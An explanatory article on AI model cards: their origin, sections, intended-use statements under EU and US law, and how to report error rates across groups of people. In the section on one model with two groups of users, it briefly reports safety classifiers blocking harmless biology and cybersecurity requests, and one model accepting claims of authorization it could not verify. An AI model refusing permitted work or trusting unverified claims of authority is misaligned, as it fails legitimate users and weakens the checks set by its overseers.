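# Model cards: intended use, performance reporting and the security limits on disclosure

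## What a model card is and where it came from

A model card is a document that the developer of an AI model publishes with it, stating what the model is for, how well it performs and for whom, and where it fails. A model here means a program that has learned its behavior from data. Nobody can tell from its code how it will process a new face or an unfamiliar sentence, so somebody has to test it and write down the results.

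Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name and format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, where they proposed that developers attach a model card to every model they release. Eight of the nine researchers were at Google and one was at the University of Toronto. They presented the paper in Atlanta in January 2019, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

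### The problem in 2018

By 2018, trained models were already used in health care, hiring, education and policing, with very little documentation and often none. Organizations had no way to learn about a model's systematic errors before using it, and the errors surfaced only when the people harmed by them complained. In one well-known case, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports that the systems were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women.

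A single accuracy figure averaged over everybody can hide a gap of that size. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers, before releasing a model, to state its intended use (the tasks, users and settings they made it for) and to provide a disaggregated evaluation (separate test results for each group or condition).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" draws on precedents from older industries. Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component, giving its performance under different test conditions. The paper's case for breaking results down by group comes from car safety and medicine. Crash testers introduced dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Women overdosed on drugs that developers had tested only on men, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration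 required developers to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

The comparison with electronics datasheets and drug trials is generous to model cards. Electronics datasheets rely on standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which specify how to test a component and draw on close to 20,000 experts. In drug trials, a regulator reviews the evidence. Machine learning in 2018 had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged. A developer who fills in a model card both chooses the tests and reports the results.

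### Nine sections on one or two pages

The proposed card is one to two pages long and has nine sections:

1. Model details: the developer gives its name, the model's date, version and type, the license, and an address for questions.
2. Intended use: the developer names the tasks and users it had in mind, and also the out-of-scope uses, which a reader might try but for which the model is unsuitable.
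3. Factors: the developer lists the conditions that may change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera that took the picture, or the lighting.
4. Metrics: the developer explains which measures of performance it chose and why, and at what score the model's answer flips from "no" to "yes".
5. Evaluation data: the developer identifies the datasets it used for testing, with the reasons for choosing them and the steps it took to prepare them.
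6. Training data: the developer describes the data from which the model learned, in as much detail as the test data where that is possible.
7. Quantitative analyses: the developer reports the results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, such as age together with gender.
8. Ethical considerations: the developer sets out the harms it foresaw, who might suffer them, and what it did to reduce them.
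9. Caveats and recommendations: the developer adds whatever remains, for instance a group of people missing from the test data.

The sections of a model card depend on one another. A model's purpose determines which conditions matter, and those conditions determine what a fair test must include. For the third section, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to list the factors that ought to matter and, separately, the factors they tested, and to explain any difference. For example, skin type is relevant to a face detector, but a developer may have no test set with skin-type labels. The developer should then list skin type as relevant and say that they did not test it, so that a buyer can run the missing test before relying on the model.

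Mitchell and colleagues offered the list as a starting point for developers to tailor. Their two sample cards, for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, take up about a page each. They allowed developers to withhold proprietary training techniques and private information, and asked those who could not describe their training data in full to give at least the distribution of groups within it. They made these exceptions to protect commercial confidentiality and privacy, not to prevent hostile readers from misusing the information.

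Companies were not required to write model cards, but according to the paper, cards help customers find the right model, so a developer with a good model gains by publishing a card. This works best if competitors also publish cards with comparable figures. If only one developer reports a weakness, it may look worse than rivals that did not disclose theirs.

### Readers and caveats

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes seven kinds of reader. Machine learning practitioners would use a card to judge whether a model suits a task and to track its performance over time. Model developers would compare its results with those of their own systems, and software developers would design products around its predictions. Policymakers would learn how such a system can fail the people it affects, and organizations would decide whether to adopt it. People with some knowledge of the field would learn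 how they might adapt the model, by further training or by adding rules. People affected by the model might use the card to understand it or to seek a remedy.

A two-page model card has to serve readers whose interests can conflict, even over a single number. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operator of a detection system wants few misses and the people being watched want few false alarms. They recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. They left the question of how different readers interpret a card to later research.

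"Model Cards for Model Reporting" warns that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". It describes standardization strict enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, whether or not the developer intends to mislead, as unlikely at least in the near term. It presents the card as one tool among several, alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (in which people try to make the model fail) and better channels for users' complaints. The card is meant to accompany a model once a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks, not to settle whether the model should be released.

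The doubt about standardization was justified. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the US government's telecommunications agency, found that developers often cited the 2018 paper as their template but produced documents that varied widely in breadth and depth. In the card for its language model LLaMA, Meta broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a filtered copy of the web and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. For its successor, LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data that contained nothing from Meta's own products. NTIA pointed out that such omissions make it hard for a reader to tell whether the developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

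### Neighboring documents

Several other kinds of document accompany AI models, and people use their names imprecisely. The most reliable way to tell them apart is by what each one describes.

A machine learning datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote its questions in seven groups, which follow the data from the motive for collecting them to their distribution and upkeep. The questions include who paid for the collection, whether the people in the data consented, and whether they can withdraw. The answers don't depend on which model is later trained on the data, so it makes sense to record them once, in a separate document. Gebru also worked on the model card paper. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests that a card come with datasheets for the model's training and test data.

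A technical report describes how a developer built and tested a model or family of models, and is at least as long as an academic paper. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), model cards provide essential information, including known limitations and safety performance, while technical reports are for readers who want more on capabilities and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The card is eight pages long and covers one model, while the matching technical report covers the Gemini 2.5 series. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) keeps the same statement of purpose.

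An evaluation report explains what the evaluators were testing for, how they tested for it and what they found. The developer or an outside laboratory may write it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is close to an evaluation report, though it also covers safeguards. It has sections on independent external testing and on threat modeling, which means working out how someone might misuse the model. It also has a section on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing effort that testers use to try to get a model's best performance.

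A card usually gives only the conclusions of such tests, and the developer may have run them on a different model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google relied on tests for the most severe risks that it had run on Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Pro had not reached any of the company's danger thresholds, and Flash was less capable, so Google concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach them either. The inference is reasonable, and Google stated it openly, but a hurried reader could easily think that Google had run those tests on Flash itself.

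A system card describes a whole system, meaning one or more models together with the software, safeguards and people around them. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) makes the case for a separate document. Meta's image classifiers all predict what is in a picture, but one product may use the prediction to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts. A model card for the classifier would be the same in both cases, and an Instagram user would learn little from it about either product. Meta's first system card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. The underlying proposal came from *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, which called for an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data.

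*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) had already proposed documentation for AI services, modelled on the declarations in which suppliers in other industries describe a product's origins and safety testing. More recently, *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argued that businesses need documentation of the system as well as the model to manage the risks of using it. Developers of the most capable models now commonly use the name "system card" for long reports on a model and its safeguards, so readers can no longer tell from the title alone how much of the surrounding product the document covers.

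The distinction matters in practice because a claim that is true of a model can be false of a product built on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of how the model handles long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Another model played the user, following a specification from the company's policy experts, and a conversation counted as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The model succeeded in 60% of conversations (±14 points) when it was given no added instructions and tested through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to send it requests. It succeeded in 94% (±7 points) on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, where it first receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on safety.

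Both tests used the same underlying model. The 60% rate of appropriate responses in these conversations describes the bare model fairly but is badly wrong for claude.ai. Applying the 94% figure to the bare model is more dangerous, because a company that built a counseling app on that model and quoted the figure would be promising its users a level of care that nobody had measured in its product. Even the 94% doesn't fully describe claude.ai, since Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time monitoring that it adds in production.

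Capability figures need the same care. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark, labeled as Mythos 5.2's. Fable's safeguards reroute the queries they flag to a less capable model, so a Fable customer who sends in cybersecurity work will often get that model's answer.

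## Intended use: saying what a model is for

Mitchell and colleagues proposed dividing the intended-use section of a model card into primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses.

Primary uses are the tasks the developer had in mind. The developer can define them broadly or narrowly, as long as the reader can tell which. A program that identifies plants anywhere in the world and one that identifies plants of the Pacific Northwest may look the same on a phone, but only the first is meant for a gardener in Portugal. Primary users are the people the developer had in mind, such as hobbyists or businesses. This helps a reader guess how well the model handles unusual inputs. A developer that expected hobbyists probably didn't test the model on everything a bank's customers might upload.

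Mitchell and colleagues based the entry for out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. It should cover technologies that people could confuse with the model, and settings similar enough to the intended one that somebody will try the model there. One of their sample warnings rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and directs readers who have color images to a different model. The second is more helpful because it gives readers an alternative.

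### Two narrow models

The paper's sample card for a smile detector lists three intended uses: drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photographs in an album. It names younger audiences as the main users. It rules out using the model to detect emotion because the people who labeled the training photographs recorded whether a face looked as if it was smiling, not what the person felt.

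A smile detector does not measure how happy customers are, though a shop manager could easily suppose that it does. Improving its accuracy would not change this, and the reason given in the card is that the training data contained no information about feelings. Even a perfect smile detector would count a miserable waiter with a polite smile as smiling.

The second sample card describes a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Its developer, Jigsaw, intended it for a wide range of uses, including helping human moderators and giving people feedback as they write. The card excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals but doesn't explain either exclusion, so readers have to infer the reasons from the rest of the page. The training labels recorded whether a comment was rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, not what its author was like. The first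 version also performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A human moderator can overrule such a mistake, but an automatic filter would have deleted the comment. A website owner in a hurry is more likely to respect the smile card's exclusion than the toxicity card's, because only the smile card explains what would go wrong.

### Capability, permission, behavior and misuse

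Suppose a company sells a chat model for drafting and summarizing documents, and a recruiter wants it to rank job applicants. In the model card's intended-use entry, the company states whether it made the model for this job. That is separate from whether the model can produce a ranking, which it almost certainly can. The company's usage policy, part of its terms, determines whether the recruiter may ask for one, and a behavior specification describes how the model ought to respond, perhaps by declining. Some recruiters will try it regardless of these documents, which makes the ranking a foreseeable misuse.

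A model's capabilities can extend far beyond its intended uses. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reports this as a danger and uses safeguards to block it. Permission to use a model for a task also doesn't guarantee that the model does it well. A usage policy may allow tutoring in Welsh although nobody has tested the model's Welsh, and Anthropic warns in the card that output quality varies by language.

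Behavior specifications are the easiest to mistake for statements of use, since both describe a developer's intentions. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* cites OpenAI's rule that its models must never generate sexual content involving minors, and Anthropic's instruction that Claude avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. These rules govern the model's conduct in whatever job a customer gives it. A model could follow all of them while ranking job applicants for a recruiter who should never have used it for that task.

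Chan also warns that a specification is only evidence of what the developer wants. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses how to stop the model from destroying data, but doesn't clearly test whether it pauses for approval when it should. Intended-use entries have the same weakness, because a developer can write that it made a model for doctors even if the model is bad at medicine.

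### Stated use in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the rules that apply depend largely on what the provider says a system is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definition of "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Regulators look for the purpose in the provider's instructions for use, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A published model card would presumably count too. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so reporting performance in the legal sense requires first settling what the system is for.

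"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the dangers of such misuse as well as those of proper use. If a provider sold a system only for drafting letters, a recruiter using it to rank applicants would be a clear example of foreseeable misuse.

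Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is such a product itself, or if its use appears on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and would not be binding even in final form. Amendments to the Act postponed the main duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

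The Act makes a similar distinction about detecting smiles. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, states that detecting a smile or a frown is not emotion recognition unless somebody uses the result to infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* discusses the same passage in connection with the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A photo app that finds smiling faces therefore falls outside the definition, but an employer who ran the same detector over video of staff to judge their morale could be breaking the law. Mitchell and colleagues made the same distinction on their sample card years before the Act, because the labels contained no emotions.

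US law on medical devices has relied on intended use for much longer. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if the company sells it for ice pops. Similarly, a smile detector in a photo app is not a medical device, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably regulate it if a company offered it for diagnosing facial paralysis. The stated use also affects how much evidence the company needs. The most common route to market requires it to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the two must have the same intended use.

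In both legal systems, a seller can't choose which rules apply through careful wording alone. The FDA's regulation refers to the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labeling, which the agency can infer from advertising, product design and distribution. The Commission's draft likewise covers examples and marketing as well as the fine print.

The two systems differ more in how they treat customers. A US doctor may generally use an approved device for a purpose not on its label, and the manufacturer's knowledge of this does not by itself give the device a new intended use. Under the AI Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

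### A model for nearly everything

Intended use is a much more useful category for a smile detector than for a large language model. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and an accurate entry for a large language model would be close to "any task involving text". Mitchell and colleagues allowed broad entries, writing that a developer who built a model simply to label images should state that as its use. But an entry this broad doesn't help developers decide which conditions to test or readers decide which uses to avoid.

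Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long but has no section headed "intended use". It refers readers to the company's Usage Policy for the prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. Beyond that, readers have to infer what the model is for from a general description and from the tests, which cover software engineering, legal work, healthcare, protein design and many other areas. This is risky because Anthropic can report a healthcare score without recommending the model to clinics.

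Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose would count as including them, and the system would count as high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

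DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues instead that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it, and so may take on the provider's duties. The two positions are compatible if the provider's exclusions determine who carries the high-risk duties. A provider that sells its system for every use would then carry those duties itself, while one that has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials would leave them to a customer who uses the system for hiring anyway.

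California also requires developers of the most capable models to publish their intended uses, so "nearly everything" will probably remain a common entry for some time. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model, may publish more useful statements. Chan argues that, for behavior specifications, the original developer serves too many kinds of customer to specify how a model should handle particular legal questions, while a company selling to lawyers has the expertise and incentive to do so. Similarly, a legal research product can have an intended-use entry as narrow as the smile detector's, even if the underlying model's entry can't be that narrow.

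### Open weights

Anybody can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can't see what people do with it or cut them off. Meta's 2023 card for the first LLaMA model named researchers as the primary intended users and warned against building applications on the model without further assessment of the risks. Meta meant to give the weights only to approved applicants, but somebody posted them online within weeks, and Meta could no longer enforce the restriction to researchers.

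A second difficulty is that people often train a downloaded model further on their own data. The adapted model may be good at tasks the original developer never tried and bad at tasks it tested, so the original entry on intended use may not describe it accurately.

The AI Act deals with part of this by attaching the duty to the product. A company that builds a system on downloaded weights and markets it under its own name is the provider of that system, and the purpose the company states is the one that counts. Anyone adapting the model can still learn from the original entry what the model's makers had in mind and which tests to repeat before using the model for anything else, but the entry cannot stop someone who downloads the weights to do harm.

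### One model, two groups of users

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a test case for the other half of the entry, the intended users, because they are a single model that Anthropic offers with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is for organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which apply through two verification programs. Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that Mythos's safeguards are more permissive mainly in those fields.

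In the 2018 format, the intended users were a clue to how robust a model was likely to be, but for this pair, being an intended user is a condition of access. The same question about a dangerous virus can be in scope for a vetted laboratory and out of scope for an anonymous customer, even though the underlying model is equally able to answer both. Testing the model alone can't reveal its intended use, because that depends on who is asking.

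Anthropic has good reason to check users' authorization outside the conversation, since anyone can type that they work in a hospital laboratory. According to its card for the previous pair of models, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorization it could not verify.

Safeguards for the general public also stop legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that its cybersecurity classifiers, the programs that flag risky exchanges, block some harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company reduced the biology blocks on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. Many biologists could then use Fable 5 for work that the safeguards had blocked the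 month before. Anyone relying on a description of a model's permitted uses therefore needs to know when it was written and which version of the model it covers.

A company can also build the intended use into a product. Claude Security, which ran on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic offered it to all its enterprise customers, including those without direct access to Mythos. This gave them the stronger model for one defensive job, without requiring them to read or follow a statement of its intended use.

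### Whether a stated use reduces misuse

The case for writing down a model's intended uses depends on the statement changing what people do. Someone about to misuse the model has to see the statement, understand it and have a reason to comply. If half of these people saw it, half of those understood it, and half of those complied, the statement would prevent one misuse in eight.

An engineer who downloads a model from the page that displays its card will probably see any warning the card contains, though many contain none. People who use the model through another company's product probably won't see the warning. A recruiter who pastes applications into an office assistant, for example, may not know which model it runs on.

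The smile detector's card warns against "determining affect", a psychologist's term for emotion. Plainer words would help, but readers must also believe that the warning covers their own case. A manager may accept that the detector can't read emotions and still think that counting smiles is good enough for a customer survey. The best protection against this partial understanding is the reason given on the card, that the labels recorded only appearances.

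Users have the strongest reason to comply with a stated use when they would suffer from the bad results themselves. Someone who runs color photographs through a classifier meant for black-and-white ones gets useless answers and stops. If a hiring tool ranks applicants badly, most of the harm falls on people who never chose it, and the recruiter may not notice for years. In that case, a contract or a law needs to back the statement. Someone trying to make a weapon has no reason to comply, so Anthropic relies on safeguards that work without the user's cooperation. A stated use alone can therefore be expected to prevent little beyond honest mistakes by technically competent buyers.

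Critics object that disclaimers mainly shift blame. They say a developer can sell a model to everyone, lose nothing by adding a sentence that excludes the riskiest uses, and point to that sentence when a customer predictably ignores it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, and a customer's employee does so anyway. That would count as changing the system's purpose, and the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without realizing it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The employer would struggle to meet its new duties because Microsoft would still have most of the information about how the system was built and tested.

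Defenders can reply that a stated use affects purchasing, contracts and liability even if no individual user reads it. A purchasing department can reject a model whose card excludes the job, or ask for evidence that the model can do it. Chan expects government clients, for example, to want proof that the models they buy are neutral. The buyer and seller can then write the stated use into their contract. If something goes wrong, a court or regulator can compare the exclusion with the advertisements. Under the Commission's draft, an exclusion that the marketing contradicts would not keep the system out of the high-risk class. It can also be right for responsibility to move to the buyer. An employer that ignores a clear warning chose the use, and only the employer can check the rankings against the applicants themselves.

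The reply works for exclusions that are specific, explained and consistent with how the developer sells the model. The smile card's warning about emotion meets the first two conditions. The reply fails for blanket exclusions, which legal pressure may make more common. Chan worries that if developers must show that their models follow a specification, they will make the specification vague or leave out the difficult parts. Liability for stated uses could similarly push developers to rule out medicine, law, finance and hiring in a model's card while their sales staff offer the model to hospitals, law firms, banks and recruiters.

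## Performance across groups of people

To report a model's errors group by group, a developer needs test data with enough people in every group. The standard collections of faces in 2017 didn't have enough. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two and found that darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one, a US government collection, and 7.4% in the other. The researchers therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist gave each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

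They ran the portraits through the three commercial gender classifiers, which came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the shares of each group that the classifiers got wrong:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
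| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its classifier as 94% accurate, although it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on which company's classifier was tested.

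The Face++ results show why a card also needs intersectional results, meaning results for people who share two or more characteristics. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, and its trouble with dark skin was limited to darker-skinned women. Someone who saw only the results by sex and the results by skin type would conclude that it had trouble with women and with dark skin, and would wrongly expect it to do worse on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones.

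Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw and retell one of her cases. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid took part in a failed lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men who worked in the factories, so neither total showed that Black women had no chance of a job.

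A performance gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. To check whether the African portraits were just worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African parliament alone, where the pictures were consistent and skin types varied most. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They still cautioned that skin color might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training photographs. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect on the classifiers' decisions.

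Results differ less between groups for the related task of finding faces in pictures. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports that commercial services tested on deliberately degraded photographs had an average error score of 8.5% for lighter-skinned people and 9.7% for darker-skinned people. The gap was widest among younger men, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men. Dim lighting raised the error rates for both skin types, all genders and all ages. A buyer has to deal with such a gap whatever its cause, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix it, because more photographs of dark skin won't solve a problem that comes from hairstyles or lighting.

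### Four error rates

"Wrong" can mean several things, and the differences matter as soon as anybody compares groups. Suppose a program looks at photographs of moles from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have skin cancer. It flags 90 of the 100, and also 90 of the 900 healthy people. A table called a confusion matrix sorts everyone by the truth and by the program's answer:

| | Has cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
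| Program flags the mole | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) |
| Program clears the mole | 10 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

Four error rates follow from it, and different people have reason to care about each.

- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), here 90 / 900, or 10%. It matters most to healthy people, who may have a needless biopsy.
- The false negative rate is FN / (FN + TP), here 10 / 100, or 10%. It matters most to people with cancer.
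- The false discovery rate is FP / (FP + TP), here 90 / 180, or 50%. It matters to the clinic that has to follow up every alarm, and to a patient who has just received one.
- The false omission rate is FN / (FN + TN), here 10 / 820, or about 1.2%. It matters to a patient who has just heard that a mole is harmless and wants to know how far to trust that.

So a salesman can say that the program wrongly flags one in ten healthy people, a dermatologist can say that half its alarms are false, and both are right. Both rates count the healthy people who were flagged, but the false positive rate divides that count by the number of healthy people, and the false discovery rate divides it by the number of people flagged.

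Even specialists mix these rates up. Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the false discovery rate, but the counts in their paper add up only if the error rate is the share of each group that the classifier got wrong. The sample card for the smile detector in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" garbles its definitions of false discovery and false omission. A developer can easily prevent such confusion by printing the fraction that defines each rate next to its name.

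All four rates also depend on the decision threshold, the score at which the program's answer changes from "clear" to "flag". A higher threshold generally produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Buolamwini and Gebru criticized the face companies for fixing the threshold themselves, so customers could not choose the balance between the two kinds of error. Mitchell and colleagues suggested putting a slider in online model cards so that readers could move the threshold and see how the error rates change.

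### How small groups widen the margin of error

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 positive cases (those a classifier should find), 900 from one group and 100 from another. The classifier finds 828 (92%) of the positives in the larger group and 62 (62%) in the smaller. Its overall rate is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%, which doesn't show the much lower rate for the smaller group.

The figure for the smaller group is also less certain. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side, which is about 2 points for the larger group and about 10 for the smaller one. The intervals are roughly 90% to 94% and 52% to 72%, far enough apart that chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

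If 25 of the 100 people in the smaller group are over 65, and the classifier finds about the same share of them, the interval for them widens to about 19 points either way, or 43% to 81%. A card could still report that these people fare worse than the larger group, but the true gap might be as small as 11 points or as large as 49. To halve an interval, the developer needs four times as many cases.

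Reporting results for intersections of groups leaves few examples in each. Two sexes, three age bands, six skin types and two kinds of lighting make 72 combinations, so 1,000 positive cases spread evenly over them would leave about 14 in each. If each combination has a 95% confidence interval, three or four of the 72 intervals should miss the true value by chance. A developer that slices the data every possible way and reports the worst slice will therefore often be reporting noise. This is a good practical reason to choose groups as Mitchell and colleagues asked, by considering the intended use and who is vulnerable to unfair treatment.

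Gender Shades does well by this measure. It included about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for them has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Some of its perfect scores are weaker evidence. All three classifiers correctly classified every lighter-skinned South African woman, but there were only about 27 of them, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would have had roughly a 6% chance of making no errors on a group that small.

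### Why the error rates cannot all match

In general, a model cannot have all the same error rates for every group. This is arithmetically impossible because groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are truly positive. Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* for tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

In a hypothetical example, 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A reoffend, as do 200 of the 1,000 in group B. A risk tool misses 20% of the reoffenders in each group, and 20% of the people it flags in each group do not reoffend. In group A, it correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 40 of 800, a rate of 5%. Defendants who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be labeled "high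 risk" in group A as in group B.

A developer could instead equalize the false positive rates at 20% each. In group B the tool would then flag 160 reoffenders and 160 other people, so half of its flags there would be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. A judge would be wrong to treat a "high risk" label the same way for both groups.

The general relation, with p for the base rate, is:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

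Here FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have different base rates p and the tool produces both false positives and false negatives, at least one of the three error rates must differ between the groups.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Angwin and colleagues had reported in 2016, for the news organization ProPublica, that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk but 23.5% of white defendants. The tool's vendor answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis supports both claims, which rest on different error rates. At most thresholds, the false discovery rates were about equal for the two groups, but the false positive and false negative rates were not. The base rates are also open to dispute,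 because the data record arrests, not crimes.

A developer that calls its model fair has to state which error rates it compared across groups and why. Mitchell and colleagues note that equal false negative rates meet a criterion called equality of opportunity, and that equal false negative and false positive rates together meet equality of odds. The intended use should guide the choice. A developer should give priority to false positives if a flag can keep somebody in jail, but to false negatives if a miss leaves a child in danger and a human reviewer checks every flag. The card should give each group's rates as well as the gaps between them, because a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

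### Results on the two sample cards

The smile detector's card gives all four error rates by sex, by age and by the two combined. Annotators had labelled each face as male or female and as young or old. At the chosen threshold, the rates are between 4% and 14%. Mitchell and colleagues computed 95% intervals by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many new samples from the test photographs and measuring how much the results vary.

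The smile detector's false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so when it labeled an older man as smiling, it was often wrong. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole than for women, which means it missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help. They also suggested that the detector would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence, as in an app that picks out happy moments from an album. Such an app would still miss a larger share of men's smiles than women's.

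The high false discovery rate for older men might come from their smiling less often than other people in these celebrity photographs, rather than from how the detector handles their faces. By Chouldechova's arithmetic, a lower base rate of smiling means that a larger share of a group's "smiling" labels will be wrong, even if the false positive rate is the same for everyone. The printed card doesn't list the base rate for each group, so a reader can't tell whether this explains the result.

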